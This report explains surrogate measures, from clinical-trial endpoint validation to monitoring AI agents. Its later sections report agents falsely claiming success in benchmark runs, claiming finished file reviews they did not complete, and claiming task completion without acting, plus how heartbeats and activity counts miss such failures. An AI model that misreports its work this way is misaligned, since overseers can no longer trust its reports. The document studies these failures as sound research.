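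In the eye trial, the treatment effect on the log-odds scale was 0.66 before adjustment for the surrogate and 0.36 after it, which gives a PE of 0.45. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.30 to 4.35, so the surrogate might have explained none of the effect or more than four times it. The interval is wide because PE is calculated by dividing by β, the unadjusted effect, which the trial estimated imprecisely. According to Freedman and his co-authors, a usable estimate requires a treatment effect of more than four standard errors. Few trials find an effect that strong, and those that do have little need for a surrogate because they already show a clear effect on the outcome itself.

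PE also isn't really a proportion. For continuous measures, expressed in standard units, Buyse and Molenberghs show that

PE = ρ × α / β

where α is the effect of Z on S, and ρ is the correlation between S and T after adjusting for treatment. Suppose that S predicts T perfectly within each arm, so that ρ is 1, and that the treatment moves S twice as far as it moves T. PE is then 2, and the surrogate "explains" 200% of the effect. The trouble is that PE combines how well S predicts T in individual patients with how the treatment's effect on S compares with its effect on T. A surrogate can do well on one and badly on the other.

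### From patients to trials

Buyse and Molenberghs replaced PE with a separate measure for each of these. The treatment-adjusted association between S and T measures individual-level surrogacy. The relative effect, RE = β / α, is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate.

The eye trial gave useful information about the adjusted association but not about the relative effect. After adjustment for treatment, the odds of losing three lines were 18.5 times as high for patients with early loss (confidence interval 8.9 to 38.8). The relative effect was 0.94, which looks nearly ideal, but its interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. The trial had 190 pairs of surrogate and outcome values for estimating the association, but only one pair of treatment effects. Predicting a new drug's effect from the relative effect also requires assuming that doubling the effect on the surrogate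 would double the effect on the outcome, which a single trial can't test.

Buyse and colleagues therefore turned in 2000 to meta-analysis, the pooling of many trials. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe a version with two stages. First, researchers estimate the effect on the surrogate, α_i, and the effect on the true outcome, β_i, separately for each trial i. Then they fit a line through these pairs:

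β_i = λ₀ + λ₁α_i + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β_i that this line accounts for. If it is close to 1, trials with larger effects on the surrogate reliably had correspondingly larger effects on the outcome. A separate individual-level R² measures how closely S and T are associated among patients within the same trial.

The meta-analytic approach requires much weaker causal assumptions than Prentice's. His criteria combine the treatment's effect on S with the relationship between S and T, so they depend on understanding that relationship correctly. The meta-analytic approach instead relates the treatment's effect on S to its effect on T, and randomization makes both effects trustworthy within each trial. S doesn't have to cause T, as long as the effects of treatments on S predict their effects on T.

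This approach requires data from many trials, because each trial provides only one point, however many patients it enrolled. Each point also has its own estimation error. Analysts can correct for that error, but Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, report that the usual models for survival times often fail to produce an estimate when the correction is included. Researchers with too few trials sometimes treat each hospital in a large trial as a separate trial. This provides more points, but they all concern the same treatment, so researchers can't tell from them whether the surrogate works for other treatments.

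It is also unclear how high the trial-level R² should be. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses fixed cut-offs, while Weir and Taylor think context must matter too. Sofeu and Rondeau relay a more basic objection from Gail and colleagues. Unless R² is exactly 1, which never happens in practice, a prediction from the surrogate retains some error however many patients the new trial enrols. If the trial measures the true outcome directly, the error shrinks towards zero as the trial grows.

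### The surrogate threshold effect

Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical measure in 2006, the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest effect on S from which researchers can predict, with reasonable confidence, that the treatment will benefit T. For any effect on S, the line through past trials gives a predicted effect on T and a prediction interval around it. The threshold is the effect on S at which the lower end of that interval reaches zero.

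Suppose that past trials predict an effect on T half as large as the effect on S, give or take 4 percentage points. The threshold is then 8 points. A drug that improves S by 5 points has a predicted benefit of 2.5 points, but the interval runs from −1.5 to 6.5, so the drug may be harmful. A drug that improves S by 12 points has a predicted benefit of 6 points, with an interval from 2 to 10. (Real intervals also widen as the new effect moves away from those in the past trials.)

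The threshold expresses a surrogate's weakness in units that a trial team can use. A poor surrogate has a wide prediction interval and therefore a high threshold, perhaps one that no plausible treatment could reach. But the calculation needs results from several trials, and it assumes that effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome are related in the same way for the new treatment as for the old ones.

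### Principal stratification

In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin took a different approach, in which every patient has two potential surrogate values, S(1) with the treatment and S(0) without it. Patients with the same pair of values form a group called a principal stratum. A patient belongs to the same stratum whichever treatment they receive, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a stratum is fair, unlike comparing patients who have the same observed S.

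In this framework, S is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no effect on T among patients whose surrogate it would leave unchanged (S(0) = S(1)). Frangakis and Rubin called this requirement causal necessity. They also required S to predict T well in a future study that measures only S. The main difficulty is that nobody can observe both of a patient's potential surrogate values, so researchers need further assumptions to work out which stratum each patient belongs to.

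### A worked example of the surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) defined the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even when a surrogate meets the standard statistical definition or the definition of a principal surrogate.

Suppose S is either on or off. In 60% of patients the treatment switches S on, and having S on lowers the chance of recovery by 0.1. In the other 40% the treatment switches S off, and having S on raises the chance of recovery by 0.3.

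| | 60% of patients | 40% of patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of treatment on S | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Effect of S on the chance of recovery | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.06 |
| Effect of treatment on the chance of recovery | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.18 |

Within each group, the effect of treatment on recovery is the product of the two effects above it. This isn't true in the average column, where multiplying 0.2 by 0.06 gives a small benefit of 0.012 but the true average effect is a loss of 0.18. Nobody benefits, because the treatment gives S to the patients whom S harms and takes it away from those whom S helps.

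S is even a principal surrogate here. Causal necessity requires that the treatment not affect the outcome in patients whose S it leaves unchanged, and there are no such patients because the treatment changes S in everyone.

The data from such a trial could look encouraging. Suppose that the two arms are the same size and that, in each arm, half of the patients with S off recover. Across the whole trial, 56% of patients with S on recover, compared with 50% of those with S off. The treatment raises the share of patients with S on from 40% to 60%, yet recovery falls from 62% to 44%. Researchers who recorded recovery would see the harm. They would also see that the independence criterion fails, because among patients with S on, 80% of the untreated recover but only 40% of the treated. If they recorded only S in their next trial, they would see the 20-point improvement but miss the fall in recovery.

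### Two other routes to the paradox

In the example, the treatment affects S in one group of patients, but S helps a different group. Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, described this failure of transitivity in 2013 as one of three routes to the paradox. The other two are confounding and a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome.

The off-target effects that Fleming blames for the deaths in CAST are direct effects, because they affect the true outcome without passing through the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* adds that a drug with a larger effect on the surrogate should still do more for survival if every drug carries much the same toxic risk, but that a larger effect may bring no benefit if the risk grows in proportion to it.

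Confounding arises when something else influences both S and T. Suppose half of patients are robust and half are frail, and S is on in 80% of the robust patients and 20% of the frail ones. With S off, 80% of robust patients and 40% of frail ones recover, and switching S on lowers each figure by 10 points. Yet 62% of patients with S on recover, compared with 48% of those with S off, because most patients with S on are robust. A treatment that switched S on in everyone would reduce overall recovery from 55% to 50%.

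VanderWeele turned the three routes into questions to ask before relying on a surrogate: whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly, whether confounding might explain the link between surrogate and outcome, and whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate matters. MacCormick and colleagues say that answering "probably not" to all three justifies more confidence, but they stress that the answers are subjective. A "yes" doesn't rule a surrogate out, since it may still correctly show whether the treatment helps or harms. The questions are most useful for making a team write down how it thinks the treatment works. A team asking them about torcetrapib would have had to consider whether the drug did anything besides change cholesterol.

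### How far a surrogate can travel

Researchers can tell whether the paradox occurred in a study that measured both S and T, so the risk lies in later studies that measure only S. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) gives the conditions for using existing observational data to choose a surrogate for a future experiment. Patients who received different treatments must be comparable after adjustment for their background characteristics. Among patients with the same characteristics and surrogate values, treatment must make no further difference to the outcome. The relationships in the old data must also hold in the new experiment. The method fails if the treatment affects the outcome directly, and the choice is difficult when a surrogate is only correlated with the real, unmeasured cause.

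The relationship between surrogate and outcome is unlikely to stay exactly the same in a new study, so several recent papers examine how much it could change before the paradox became likely. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, consider a completed Study A, which measured S and T, and a new Study B, which measured only S. Their method has four steps:

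1. Use Study A to estimate a curve for each arm that gives the average outcome at each value of the surrogate.
2. Generate hundreds of alternative pairs of curves that depart at random from the originals by a controlled amount.
3. Apply each pair to the surrogate values in Study B to obtain a possible treatment effect on T.
4. Count how often that effect is negative.

The share of negative effects is called the "resilience probability". The name is confusing, because a high resilience probability means the paradox is likely. The method also produces a "resilience bound", which is a low percentile of the simulated effects. If the 10th percentile is above zero, at least 90% of the simulated effects are beneficial. The "resilience set" contains the amounts of departure from Study A for which the bound stays at or above zero.

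Hsiao and colleagues applied the method to two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two. Study A had 830 patients and Study B had 352. The surrogate was the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The resilience probability was 0.014 and the bound was 0.41, which suggests a low risk of the paradox. But the researchers had to choose how far the curves could depart from Study A, because one study cannot show how much the relationship varies between studies. When they allowed much larger departures, the bound became negative. They also could not check the answer against the actual outcome in Study B, which had no measurements of the virus.

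With several completed studies, researchers can estimate that variation instead of choosing it. Hsiao and Parast (2026) do this in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* and test the method on simulated data, where they know the true risk. With ten past studies of 200 patients each, flexible curves gave an average estimate of 0.757 when the true probability of the paradox was 0.770, and 0.082 when it was 0.078. The assumed shape of the relationship can matter more than the amount of data. When the true probability was 0.078, an analysis that assumed straight lines gave 0.838, more than ten times the true risk.

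Hsiao and Parast's test on real patients is much less convincing. It used data on the schizophrenia drugs risperidone and haloperidol, with an 18-item symptom scale as the surrogate for a 30-item one. They treated the patients of each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study and held out two of these studies, one chosen because the paradox appeared in its results and the other because it didn't. The estimated probability of the paradox was higher in the first (0.15) than in the second (0.02), but the standard errors, 0.345 and 0.308, are too large to distinguish the two cases. Some psychiatrists had as few as six patients in an arm, so the apparent paradox may itself have been due to chance.

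In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address another source of uncertainty, which is how a patient's results with treatment relate to the same patient's results without it. A randomized trial can't show this, because it only shows how S and T behave in each arm. Other methods often assume a convenient relationship. Liu and colleagues consider a range of relationships compatible with the data, and look for the transformation of S that best approximates individual treatment effects in the worst case. They score it by how much it reduces the squared error compared with ignoring S. The score can't fall below zero, because ignoring S is always an option, and it shrinks towards zero when the data can't rule out that S and T respond in opposite directions.

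Because the method guards against the worst case, it loses some predictive power when the surrogate is in fact good. It can also apply a surrogate to a population with a different mix of patients, but only by assuming that patients with the same background characteristics would have the same distribution of results in both populations. Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with kidney function, using the change after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. Like the eye trial, this is a fairly easy case because the surrogate is an earlier measurement of the same outcome, whereas a completion report is not an earlier measurement of a ledger entry.

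### Valid for which treatments, and for whom

These methods make different assumptions and need different data, but a correlation between S and T is not sufficient for any of them. Health agencies have adopted the same position. Guidance from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, quoted by Weir and Taylor, states that "relying solely on patient-level association is not sufficient when evaluating surrogate endpoints".

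Fleming's demand that surrogates be validated separately for each class of treatment also has a formal basis, because Prentice's definition includes the treatment Z. Buyse and Molenberghs infer that S is a surrogate for T only with respect to a specific treatment, unless S and T are effectively the same measure. They warn that even a formally validated surrogate is open to question if a new treatment works in a substantially different way. A surrogate is also open to question in a new patient population, which may have different common causes of S and T, or more people in whom the treatment moves S the wrong way.

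Trial teams can keep checking a surrogate if they continue to collect some data on the true outcome. Manyara and colleagues recommend considering this even in trials too small to detect an effect on the true outcome, because later researchers can pool the results to validate the surrogate and the data may reveal harms that the surrogate misses.

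## Why can an agent be running and busy while its job is not being done?

A heartbeat is a poor surrogate for an agent's work because agents that fail at their jobs often keep responding. Cloud engineers met this problem before agents existed. They call it gray failure, when a system passes its health checks while the people or programs that depend on it find it failing. Huang and colleagues introduced the term in 2017. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) summarises their view that such failures lie behind most cloud incidents.

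### Healthy to the monitor, failing for the user

Gray failures happen because the monitor measures something different from what the user experiences. AWS's *Gray failures*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, illustrates this with three applications that depend on one service. They normally wait 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds for a response, and the service raises an alarm if the average exceeds 60. When the first application's wait rises to 70 milliseconds, the average stays just under 60 and there is no alarm, but that application is waiting 40% longer and may start to abandon requests. Similarly, if one small bank began rejecting the refund agent's payments, the retailer's overall figures might barely change even though none of that bank's customers were getting their refunds.

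In AWS's other example, which doesn't depend on averages, a network fault breaks some of the connections between a group of servers and their database. The servers pass their status checks, the load balancer (which distributes requests among them) counts them as healthy, and the database service reports that the database is healthy too. Each check is correct about its own component, but none tests the connections that users need.

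Agents can fail this way for more reasons than ordinary software. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MeshHeal*, define a gray failure in an agent as a lasting decline in its ability to solve some tasks while it still responds in the correct format. The cause may be stale memory, a broken tool, a change in the underlying model or too much text for the model to handle, and none of these has to interrupt a heartbeat. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) adds that an agent whose planning has failed can still return HTTP 200, the web's code for a successful request, which Kubernetes's liveness check would count as healthy. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting agent activity, therefore treats being alive as only the first of several things to report, along with the agent's health and tasks.

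Between April and June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which a personal assistant system failed while its automated indicators stayed green. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner by chat. In one incident, the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The software running the agent reserved that file for its own heartbeat routine, and any text in it caused the model to answer messages with a bare acknowledgement. Another component removed such acknowledgements from outgoing messages. The owner received only empty replies for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed.

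Other incidents lasted longer. Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days, partly because the operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools. The tools returned nothing, and the monitoring software recorded this as normal. Wu also found 67 checks that had passed for months because they were running an empty command. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person reading its output noticed about 70% of the silent failures.

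That percentage can't be applied to other systems. Wu designed and operated the assistant and classified the incidents with the help of an AI model, without independent reviewers. The study included only failures that the automated indicators had missed, so the tests were bound to do badly. The study shows that a heavily tested agent can fail silently for weeks, but not how often this happens.

### What a heartbeat reveals

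Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an event after new evidence, shows how much an operator can learn from a heartbeat. Suppose that the refund agent pays 81% of requests correctly, as version A did. Suppose also that the process handling a request keeps sending its heartbeat in 99.9% of the requests that succeed and 98% of those that fail. Then

P(success | heartbeat) = (0.81 × 0.999) / (0.81 × 0.999 + 0.19 × 0.98) ≈ 0.813

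P(success | no heartbeat) = (0.81 × 0.001) / (0.81 × 0.001 + 0.19 × 0.02) ≈ 0.176

Seeing a heartbeat raises the estimated chance that a request succeeded from 81% to 81.3%, while a missing heartbeat lowers it to about 18%. A missing heartbeat is much stronger evidence because it is 20 times as common in failed requests as in successful ones, while a heartbeat is almost as common in failed requests as in successful ones.

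In a week with 10,000 requests, the heartbeat would be missing in about 46, and about 38 of those would be failures, so an alarm for missing heartbeats is worth having. But 1,900 requests would fail in total, and the other 1,862 failures would have a normal heartbeat. Checking more often wouldn't help unless more of the failures interrupted the heartbeat. If half of them did, a normal heartbeat would raise the estimated chance of success to 89%. Wu's 67 empty checks gave no information, because they passed whether or not anything was wrong.

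### A table of failures that metrics miss

Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, tries to list the failures that standard metrics miss. Two of the seven are gray failures. A tool that is timing out may return old or incomplete data in a valid format, and the agent then makes a bad decision without any error appearing in the logs. A system under heavy load may skip steps in order to answer within its time limit, so its response times look good while its decisions get worse. The other five are:

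- an early mistake on which later steps build;
- outputs that become repetitive;
- different decisions on the same request, depending on how it arrives;
- correct decisions with wrong explanations;
- gradual optimisation of a stand-in at the expense of the real goal.

In a table, Pandey rates how well five standard measures detect each of seven failures. Two measures score how closely a text matches a reference answer, one is accuracy, and two are benchmarks for agents and chat models. Of the 35 ratings, 31 are "no detection" and four are "partial". Pandey's own monitoring framework has a tick for all seven.

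Most of these ratings are Pandey's judgement. The experiments used synthetic data and covered four of the failures (the early mistake, the degraded tool, the repetitive outputs and the wrong explanations). They compared the new framework only with accuracy, not with the text scores or the benchmarks. At most four of the 35 ratings therefore have experimental support, and even for those the accuracy figures were part of the simulation.

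The test for repetitive outputs shows the problem. Pandey held accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88 while reducing the number of output categories from 20 to 3. The framework's diversity score fell from 0.200 to 0.030, but this was inevitable because the score is the number of categories divided by the 100 outputs. The framework's entropy measure, which reflects how evenly the outputs are spread across categories, did worse because it was slightly higher in the fourth period, with eight categories, than in the healthy first period.

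Pandey says all seven failures come from experience with very large production systems, but gives no production data. The table is useful as a list of faults to test for, but not as evidence of how often standard metrics miss them.

### When more activity means less progress

A heartbeat usually gives no information about results, but an activity count can be worse, because it may rise when something goes wrong, for example when an agent repeats work or does work that isn't needed. *SentinelBench* (Kunzler Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks that consist mostly of waiting, such as watching a jobs page and applying when a suitable post appears. Reloading the page doesn't make the post appear any sooner. In 20 of the tasks the expected event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when time runs out.

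In one experiment, some agents had a plain sleep tool, which pauses for a set time before the agent checks again. Others had a tool that waits until the page meets a condition. With GPT-5.4 and tasks lasting 40 minutes, agents with the sleep tool completed 56% of tasks, and agents with the waiting tool completed 69%. The sleep tool could also make a run cost about ten times as much ($4.65 against $0.48), because the agents used many more tokens. An operator who took high token use as a sign of work would have preferred the sleep tool, even though agents using it completed fewer tasks.

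A failure can also count as a success. If the retailer closes every ticket after three days of silence, a customer who gives up on a refund and stops writing counts the same as a satisfied one. Similarly, if the retailer calls a ticket "resolved" when the customer doesn't write again, and "contained" when the conversation never reaches a human employee, both figures rise when customers give up. In the running example, at least 1,400 of the tickets that version A closed, and 1,900 of those that version B closed, did not end in a correct refund.

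*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug caused some users to see very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set long-term goals for its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success. The figures rose because users who couldn't find what they wanted searched again and clicked on more advertisements, which were now more relevant than the results.

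Kohavi and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. An experiment's design fixes the number of users, so only sessions per user and queries per session can show an effect. Bing wants sessions per user to rise, because satisfied users come back more often. It generally wants queries per session to fall, because people who find an answer quickly need fewer searches. The bug raised total queries, but it is a bad sign when people have to search more to find the same answer.

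Splitting the count doesn't solve the problem completely, because queries per session can also fall when users give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing them only as long as users complete their tasks. Checking that condition requires some measure of the true outcome, which the count was supposed to replace. They also infer the long-term damage from their expectation that users with poor results would eventually move to a competitor, but they report no data on whether the users affected by the bug did so.

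### Busy with the wrong tasks

An agent that looks for its own work can be busy with tasks that nobody needs. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) studied agents meant to run continuously as office assistants. It simulated six months at a company, with emails, chats, calendars, documents and business records. Simulated events gave 44 employees a total of 120 tasks. The agent has to find these tasks by reading an employee's workspace as it stood on one day and listing what the employee still has to do. It then attempts each listed task that matches a real one.

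The benchmark grades the result by comparing the workspace before and after the attempt, without using a language model. An email counts only if it reached the right mailboxes, and the agent's own report of the outcome makes up at most a tenth of a task's score.

The team ran the same agent software with 17 different models, three times each. Over the 51 runs, the agents listed 1,663 tasks that the employees didn't have, or about 33 per run. Of these false positives, 60% were requests that someone had already answered, 28% were requests to a colleague, and 13% came from background material that contained no request.

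The benchmark did not let agents carry out these false tasks, so it can't measure the harm they would have done. In a real office, an agent that acted on them would have made more tool calls, sent more messages and reported more completed tasks. False tasks also don't lower the benchmark's overall score. The agent running Grok 4.7 reopened 68 finished requests per run and still ranked fourth out of 17.

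Finding a real task did not guarantee a good result. The agents made 4,943 attempts at tasks that they had correctly identified:

| Result of the attempt | Share |
|---|---|
| Full credit | 49.8% |
| Stopped to ask a question or reported being blocked | 17.9% |
| Wrong or incomplete content | 15.0% |
| Wrong record, audience or channel | 10.2% |
| Claimed completion without a change that could be graded | 5.3% |
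| Misjudged whether the question had an answer, or used the wrong format | 1.9% |

More than half of the imperfect attempts earned partial credit. How often agents claimed to have finished without acting depended heavily on the model. This happened in 27.5% of the attempts with GPT-5.4 mini, and the next highest rate was 14.8%.

The results also show that action is only loosely related to success. With Kimi K2.6, the agent made the required kind of change, such as sending an email or updating a record, for 92% of the real tasks it found, compared with 83% to 92% for the five strongest models. But its average execution score was only 0.57, while theirs ranged from 0.68 to 0.74. An operator who checked only whether the agent acted would have rated Kimi K2.6 as highly as the best of those five.

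Too little action was a clearer warning. GPT-6.1 Sol made the required kind of change for only 65% of the tasks it found, mainly because it stopped to ask questions, and its execution score was 0.55. Even this warning depends on the setting, because the benchmark allows one attempt per task, whereas in a real office someone might have answered its questions.

A count of tool calls can mislead, as two runs on the same request illustrate. An employee asked a colleague which jobs in an experiment had failed and why, and mentioned that nothing had arrived by email. Claude Opus 5.5 made 20 tool calls, emailed the correct answer and received full credit. GPT-5.6 Sol made 51 calls and found the same answer, but posted it in the chat and received no credit. Two runs are only an illustration, and the zero may seem harsh, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not deliver the answer as requested.

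All these results come from one simulated company and one design of agent, so the percentages may differ considerably elsewhere.

### More code, but how much more software?

Programming offers unusually detailed data on activity and results because developers' tools record many of the steps between writing a line of code and publishing a program. Two 2026 studies of developers who used AI tools help show how far activity can be used as a measure of results. People and AI produced the code together, so neither study measures what agents achieve alone.

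In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. They estimated the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

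The effect shrank at each step towards a finished product. Developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks where people still have to review code and launch products. In their model, human effort and AI output are strong complements, so extra code is of limited use without extra human work.

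The study comes close to a test of trial-level surrogacy, since it estimates how different tools affected both activity and a later result. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while all three kinds of tool together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. Activity and releases both increased, so this is not a surrogate paradox, but releases rose less relative to commits when all three were used. A team that predicted the combined effect from the autocomplete figures would have expected releases to rise by about 50%. Two overlapping estimates are far too few to calculate a useful trial-level R².

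Releases are themselves only a surrogate for useful software. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be of low quality, or people may need more time to discover them. The data are consistent with both explanations, and they exclude most software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses.

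He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company of the second kind, which sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) within a year. Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. After adjusting for trends that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimate that AI use raised the number by about 46%. Two other methods gave smaller and less certain estimates.

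Developers probably did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, even though the company had made the count a target. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, so a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely.

The revert rate is weaker evidence that quality held steady. A revert usually requires someone to notice a fault, and people were checking less of the code. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review replaced part of this work. Reverts also miss service failures, code that becomes harder to maintain, and faults that developers fix in other ways. He and colleagues write that their checks "do not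 show the value of the added code".

The second study didn't measure the company's results, so it can't establish whether the number of code changes is a good surrogate for them. The increase in activity was real, but it could have brought customers large benefits, small ones or none. To find out, researchers would need to test whether customers benefited more from the work of teams whose activity rose more. Demirer and colleagues follow activity through to releases and show that activity can greatly overstate the gain, but they judge the quality of the released software only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

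## Can an agent's completion report, or another model's verdict, be trusted?

The value of a completion report depends on how often it is right. Claim precision is the share of an agent's completion reports that are correct:

claim precision = correct completion reports / all completion reports

If the refund agent reports every correct refund, claim precision is 90% for version A (8,100 of 9,000 reports) and 83% for version B (7,900 of 9,500). If either version doesn't report some of its correct refunds, its claim precision is lower.

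For a single request, the completion report is useful evidence. With version A, it raises the estimated chance of a correct refund from 81% to 90%, while a heartbeat raises it only to 81.3%. But the reports don't work for comparing the two versions, because the number of correct refunds equals the number of reports multiplied by claim precision, and both changed from A to B. With 9,500 reports, version B needed a claim precision of 85.3% to match version A's number of correct refunds.

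### How often agents falsely report success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success in two collections of public benchmark runs. The larger has 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service desk that handles airline bookings, shop orders and phone service. A program scores each run by comparing the final database with the required one, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent says. The runs used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

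The database check found 1,730 failures. Advani sorted them by matching the agent's closing message against two sets of text patterns. One set matched claims of success, such as "successfully" or "has been processed". The other matched admissions of failure, such as being unable to process a request or transferring the customer to a person. A failure with only a claim counted as a false success, one with only an admission as an honest failure, and one with both or neither as ambiguous. In a sample of 200 false successes and honest failures, human labels agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time.

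| Tasks | Runs | Failures | False successes as a share of failures | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Total | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

Operators don't know which runs failed, so the share of all runs that are false successes, where the agent fails but reports success, is more useful to them than the share of failures. The 616 false successes are 6% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of completion, claim precision would be about 93% overall and 88% for airline and retail tasks, which is close to version A's. The count is uncertain because another 361 failures are ambiguous. If all of them were false successes, the share of all runs would be about 10%.

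False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. In much of the reasoning Advani read, the model argued that the action should have worked but didn't check whether it had.

The smaller collection comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. An agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so whether it claimed success doesn't have to be inferred from its wording. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so their status was uninformative and Advani excluded them. Advani also excluded runs that stopped without a status. Of the 1,879 failed runs that remained, 1,425 (75.8%) had reported success.

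The 75.8% is the share of these 1,879 failed runs that were reported as successes. The chance that a given report of success is false also depends on the runs that succeeded. Including those, the same two designs reported success 2,014 times, and 71% of those reports were false, which is a claim precision of 29%. This is a very poor result, but the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) date from 2024 or earlier.

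### Why telecom may be different

Only 15 of the 442 telecom failures were false successes, while 79% were honest. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act and check the result, so an agent that wrongly announces a repair may learn of its mistake in the customer's next message.

Advani suggests that independent checking suppresses false success but treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only tau2-bench domain with such checking. Telecom tasks also involve fixing devices instead of changing bookings, and agents failed in 11% of telecom runs, compared with 22% in the other two domains. Several of the text patterns name refunds, reservations or orders, so they may miss false claims about a phone, although ambiguous failures were no more common in telecom than elsewhere. A proper test would give agents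 the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

### Reviews that leave files unread

An agent can also misreport how much work it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured this with OverclaimBench, in which an agent is asked to review a folder of files and write a short brief. The five tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a check of a set of mathematical proofs. The folders hold between 100 and about 500 files, few enough for the proprietary models to read in full.

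Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The researchers recorded all the text that entered the agent's context (the material its model can draw on) and counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared there. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

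A model judge then compared each agent's report with the list of untouched files. In 409 of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed that its review was complete. In 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and these groups make up 80.4% of incomplete runs and 55% of all runs. Among incomplete runs, the misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

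To find out whether this mattered, the researchers planted one to four defects in each folder. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. The false claim itself doesn't explain the difference, since agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more (76.8%). The difference came from reading, as agents reported a defect 83% of the time if they had read all the relevant lines and 2% of the time otherwise. The harm from a false claim comes afterwards, because the user has no reason to look again. A true claim is only moderately reassuring, because agents that touched every file still missed about a third of the defects.

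In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models 1,200 more times. In half of the runs, they required the main agent to hand substantial parts of the review to other agents working under it (subagents), and in the other half they prohibited this.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
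| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues stress the fourth row and conclude that delegation does not make agents more honest. Someone receiving the reports would care more about the last row, where misleading reports fell by a third because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The main agent also may not know what its subagents left unread, which would make an accurate report harder to write.

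The rates are probably higher than in everyday work. The researchers made the folders large and spread the evidence for defects across files, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Evidence before the claim

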